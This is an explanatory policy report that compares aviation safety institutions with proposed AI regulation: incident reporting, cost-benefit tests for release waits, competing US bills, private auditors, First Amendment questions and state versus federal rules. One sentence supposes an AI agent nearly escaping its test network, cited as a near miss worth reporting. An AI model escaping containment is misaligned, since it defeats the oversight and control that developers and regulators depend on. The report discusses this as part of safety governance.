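Aviation safety relies on accident investigation as well as approval. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the agency that approved the aircraft. It has a legal right to evidence. It can't make rules, but the government must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

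Confidential reporting is meant to catch problems before anyone dies. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Two years later, NASA began running a system for pilots, controllers and others to report mistakes. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA is well suited to run the system because it has no power to punish the people who report.

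When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in an approved aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type. It can also ground them all.

The US and the EU recognise much of each other's certification work under an agreement in force since 2011. One side's agency leads, and the other usually concentrates on selected issues. This avoids doing the work twice, but it can spread a mistake, as happened when European regulators accepted the original Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, they reviewed the aircraft more independently and let it return to service ten weeks after the FAA did.

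AI has partial counterparts to most of these arrangements.

| In aviation | Closest arrangement for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who make findings for the regulator | Embedded evaluators and IVOs, who come from outside the company | In most cases, a legal duty to report to a regulator |
| Independent accident investigation | Developers' own investigations; under California's AB 1, the state could order the release of information | A separate investigator with a right to logs and interviews |
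| Confidential incident reporting | California's compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protections | A neutral body that collects near misses and shares them without names |
| Orders to repair or ground | The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model; the US suspension of Fable 5 | Any way to recall published weights |
| US–EU recognition | Illinois's willingness to accept equivalent federal audits | Similar rules on both sides of the Atlantic |

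Incident reporting would be one of the easier gaps to fill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI after release, and notes that existing regulators may already have the power to act on the reports. A confidential scheme for near misses would complement it. An engineer could then report that an agent had almost escaped its test network without having to accuse a colleague or wait for real damage.

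### Rules that came from accidents

Many aviation rules exist because investigators worked out why people had died. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Manufacturers now test whole airframes for this kind of fatigue. By 2019, after decades of such work, fatal airliner crashes averaged one per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

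The one-in-a-billion target also came from experience. British officials could start with a rate of one severe accident per million hours because enough aircraft had crashed for them to estimate it. An AI regulator would have to guess the equivalent rate, and its list of possible catastrophes would be much less complete than the list for aircraft.

A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety if it covers few flights. Concorde had no fatal crash in its first 24 years of airline service, but its small fleet made only about 90,000 flights in that time. When one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, Concorde's fatal crash rate went from zero to about 11 per million flights, roughly 30 times the world average. There had been warnings, as Concorde tyres had burst or deflated 57 times before the crash, and in six cases debris had pierced a fuel tank, which also happened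 in the Paris crash.

Frontier models have even less time to build a safety record, because developers may replace a model before the rare user who could cause a disaster tries it. Regulators also cannot safely wait for accidents to learn which rules they need. An air crash usually kills a few hundred people at most and leaves wreckage that investigators can study. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill far more people before anyone traced its origin.

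Aviation regulators didn't need a long statistical record for every rule. They already required aircraft to survive single failures before the FAA put numbers on the risk in 1982. AI regulators could now require, for example, that one stolen password is never enough to copy a dangerous model's weights, and that no employee can switch off its safeguards alone.

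## Choosing between notice, a waiting period and approval

Precautions like these would make a dangerous model harder to steal or misuse, but legislators still have to decide whether its developer must wait before releasing it. They can err by letting a harmful system out or by holding back a useful one. As with drug approval, officials are likely to worry more about the first error, so a rough calculation can help weigh the two.

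### A test for whether to wait

A wait is worth imposing when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, *r* is the chance that a review finds the flaw and the developer fixes it in time, *H* is the harm this avoids, *c* is the cost of each day's delay, and *d* is the number of days.

*H* includes only harm that the wait would prevent, so *H* is close to zero if attackers can already use an equally capable model. The daily cost includes the developer's lost sales and users' losses, such as damage from attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model. Legislators also need a way to compare deaths with money. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing 50 deaths would be worth about $650 million.

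The table, whose inputs are all invented, applies a 30-day wait to three releases: the first sale of a hiring tool, a routine update to a model that runs on its developer's own computers, and the publication of the hacking model's weights.

| | Hiring tool | Routine update | Open-weight hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw (*p*) | 20% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance that review finds and fixes it (*r*) | 60% | 50% | 40% |
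| Harm avoided (*H*) | $5 million | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Expected benefit of the review (*p* × *r* × *H*) | $600,000 | $250,000 | $800 million |
| Cost of each day's delay (*c*) | $5,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| Cost of 30 days | $150,000 | $60 million | $150 million |
| Is the wait worth it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Longest wait worth imposing for this review | 120 days | 3 hours | 160 days |

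A month's wait is worthwhile for the hiring tool mostly because delay costs little, since employers can go on hiring as they did before. The wait would stop being worthwhile if delay cost more than $20,000 a day.

A flaw in the routine update would do limited harm because the developer can restore the old version within hours. Even if a serious flaw were certain, the review would save an average of $50 million, less than the $60 million cost of waiting.

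The harm matters most for the open-weight model, because nobody can recall published weights. If the developer instead kept the model on its own computers and could limit the harm to $4 billion by switching it off, the expected benefit of the wait would fall to $160 million, barely more than its cost.

Poor tests can make any of these waits worthless. If the review had only a 2% chance of finding and fixing the open-weight model's flaw, its expected benefit would be

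0.10 × 0.02 × $20 billion = $40 million

That is well below the $150 million cost of a 30-day wait. Waiting a year with the same poor tests would cost about $1.8 billion and still save only $40 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed US release rule would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

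Even with good tests, a longer wait can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose a 90-day review had a 50% chance of finding and fixing the flaw, compared with 40% for a 30-day review. The expected benefit would rise by $200 million, but the extra 60 days would cost $300 million. The benefits of the 90-day wait would still exceed its costs, but the 30-day wait would be better.

Nobody knows the chance of a serious flaw in an unprecedented model. But given the other numbers in the table, the 30-day wait for the open-weight model is worthwhile if that chance is above about 1.9%, so legislators only have to judge whether the chance is higher than that. They might also reasonably accept greater losses from delay than the calculation supports in order to avoid a catastrophe from which society couldn't recover.

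Under approval, a slow regulator keeps the system off the market (last row of the table), so approval makes sense only if the regulator can normally finish its review within the longest delay worth accepting. That seems feasible for open-weight models with strong hacking ability, because there are few of them. But thousands of suppliers might submit hiring tools, and the queue could easily exceed 120 days. For those tools, a waiting period with full reviews of a random sample would be safer.

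### The case for mandatory vetting

In the Third Way paper, Sexton wants every new frontier model to pass an independent review before release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons for acting early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and it is hard to stop the abilities from spreading.

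One objection to vetting is that it would give the government a veto over releases. Sexton replies that the government already has one and uses it inconsistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Anthropic's Fable 5, but only Fable 5 faced export controls. A law could require decisions to be time-limited, reversible and as public as practical.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models:

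- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- A revised version of the FRONTIER Act would still allow the government to block models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

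The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on licensed private auditors, or IVOs. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing profession. Sexton is open to either, and notes that private auditors might be better protected from White House pressure.

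### The case for private auditors and a light touch

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wants the government to license private auditors to examine each large developer as a whole. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, he argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation. Developers release them often, and future models may keep learning after release, perhaps differently for each user, which would leave no finished version to approve. Private auditors could also pay experts more and buy computing power faster than the government can.

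Ball makes three arguments against delay:

- Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week matters.
- People learn how to make models safe partly by watching large numbers of customers use them.
- If only a few approved organisations get the best models, people who are already powerful will become more so.

The first argument is weaker if every rival has to wait equally long, because the profitable period then starts later but isn't much shorter. The second is persuasive for a model that the developer can correct after launch, but not for one with published weights. The third is a good reason to put a time limit on any restricted release.

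Ball concedes that auditors would at first mostly check companies against their own safety frameworks, and expects better standards to develop with experience. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by someone who works at Fathom, goes further, saying that an IVO would provide "an independent crash test" of the products. Legislators would need to specify which of these jobs they wanted auditors to do. Ball discloses an affiliation with Fathom and was about to join OpenAI when his essay appeared.

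Some critics of heavy regulation also dislike this plan. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, which depend on fees from the companies they rate. Stout fears that having only a few licensed auditors would slow the spread of AI tools for defence, and prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. Identity checks for customers who want access to the most dangerous AI capabilities might also help.

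LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they get it wrong. This would work well for ordinary losses such as a deleted database, but less well for a pandemic, which could cost far more than any insurer could pay. The Dispatch warns that a government that leaves oversight to private bodies may stop learning about the technology itself.

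Light-touch rules have a practical advantage in Washington. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. But the White House is also moving towards audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

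### Political control

Requiring approval gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, argue that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic to punish it, in violation of the First Amendment. An official with power over approvals might not need to refuse one, because leaving the application unread would have the same effect.

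Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would make blocking a model much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could act only against an imminent risk on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the auditors.

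The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the test above, the court would then count the losses from delay but not the harm avoided. A better law would require the court to weigh both and to rule quickly.

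### Protection of large firms

A 30-day wait hurts a startup with one product more than a large company that can keep selling its older models. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a safety framework and a yearly audit once it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only about five companies would need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

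Company size is a reasonable way to decide who must file paperwork but a poor way to decide who needs approval before a release, because a small company can also publish dangerous model weights. It would be fairer to apply the same release rule to everyone and have the government pay for small companies' reviews.

Cooperation between large firms creates another risk, because they could use safety as an excuse to compete less. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would let developers agree to delay or limit high-risk models if they gave written notice first. Such agreements could stop a race to release a dangerous model, but officials would have to check the reasons in each notice.

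### Free speech

In the US, an approval rule might count as a prior restraint, meaning a government barrier to speech before it takes place. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are closer to instructions for a machine. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, successfully challenged a licensing rule for publishing its code, but the case left no binding precedent.

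If courts treat releasing a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to accept a licensing scheme that has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that makes the government justify any refusal. Drug-style approval fits badly with the last condition because the company must prove its product is safe. A waiting period would be easier to defend because the developer could release the model unless the government objected and proved its case. The classified standard in Executive Order 14409 would probably fail the requirement for clear standards if it became compulsory.

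Courts would also ask whether the rule targets what a model says. A rule that restricts particular topics must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, while a content-neutral rule faces an easier standard. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen might fall under the stricter standard. Mark and Scher think a careful law could still survive. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

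Milder rules carry some legal risk too. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), state laws that make AI companies disclose information may violate the First Amendment.

### The claim that audits and notices are too weak

Others think that audits and notices achieve little if nobody can stop a release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a safety group, which said the Great American AI Act draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Belfer Center's evidence that companies seldom respond publicly to serious outside findings gives this view some support.

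Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes a related criticism of Anthropic's draft, in which auditors certify themselves. Hashim quotes him predicting that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

These are good reasons for giving a regulator the power to object, but they don't show that every model needs approval. A developer that knows the regulator can stop a launch has a reason to answer its questions and fix the problems its auditor finds, even if the regulator rarely uses the power. This only works if the regulator has good enough tests to know when to object.

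### Developers outside the regulator's reach

A regulator can fine a foreign company that sells in its market, or bar it from that market, but can't stop the company from publishing model weights at home. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that verifying compliance is fundamentally harder for frontier AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

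Foreign models also reduce the benefit of blocking domestic ones. If a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in six months, permanently blocking the American hacking model would provide only about six months of protection. That could be very valuable if hospitals used the time to repair their software, but nearly worthless otherwise. If the foreign model is already available, a block would mainly deprive law-abiding Americans of the domestic one.

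The regulator could still require domestic cloud companies and download sites to give notice before they offer a foreign model above a set level of ability. It could also test the model as soon as it appeared, warn likely victims, and keep it out of critical systems such as power grids. But a determined criminal could still download the weights from abroad.

### State and federal rules

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI also prefers federal requirements, according to MLex (2026), although it supported California's new audit laws.

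Even similar state laws could conflict. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that states may measure training compute differently. One state might count failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data, while another might not. The same model could then be above the threshold in one state and below it in the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a measure such as total spending on AI research to decide which developers to cover.

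Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act and the other two bills would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the original FRONTIER Act. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

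If states keep their powers, a developer could get federal clearance on day 30 and a suspension order from California on day 31. Newsweek reports that another new California bill, SB 27, would let the state delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Several leading developers are based in California, so the state's orders could affect customers everywhere.

Some of these conflicts are easy to reduce. If a federal review takes 30 days and a state review takes 45, the developer waits 75 days when one follows the other and 45 when both start together. A shared file and a common start date would therefore save the developer 30 days.

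The federal government is better placed than the states to make decisions about releasing frontier models, because the harm can cross state lines and the federal government holds the classified evidence. States could keep their rules on uses such as hiring, and help to enforce the federal ones. But Congress shouldn't override state safety laws until the federal system is working. If a law with the SAFE AI Act's timetable overrode them on the day it passed, most of the state rules would end 18 months before their federal replacements were in place.

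### Matching the rule to the release

These matches assume that the regulator has competent testers. Without them, a waiting period or approval would mostly add delay.

| System and release | Rule | Reason | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model no more dangerous than those already available | Publication of test results | A wait would avoid little harm | Outsiders find dangerous abilities that the developer missed |
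| Routine update to a model on the developer's computers | Publication of the changes | The developer can reverse the update within hours | Serious incidents follow updates that developers called routine |
| First internal use of a frontier model | Notice | Officials need to know that the model exists, and the public can't use it yet | Models harm outsiders before officials have read the notice |
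| First sale of a hiring tool | Waiting period, with full review of a random sample | Delay is cheap, and the tool has a fixed task to test | Reviews find almost nothing, or applicants find faults that reviewers missed |
| AI system for one medical task | Approval | Reviewers can measure benefits and risks in a defined group of patients | Patients abroad benefit for years while the regulator is still deciding |
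| Frontier model with much stronger hacking ability, on the developer's computers | Waiting period of about 30 days with a power to object, then staged release | Testers can find some flaws in time, and the developer can still switch the model off | The regulator keeps objecting just to gain time, or its reviews never change a release |
| Published weights of a model with strong hacking ability | Approval, with a deadline and a right of appeal | Nobody can recall the weights | Equally capable models are already free to download |
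| Foreign open-weight model | Notice from domestic hosts, followed by official tests | The regulator can't stop publication abroad | Criminals use the model before defenders receive a warning |
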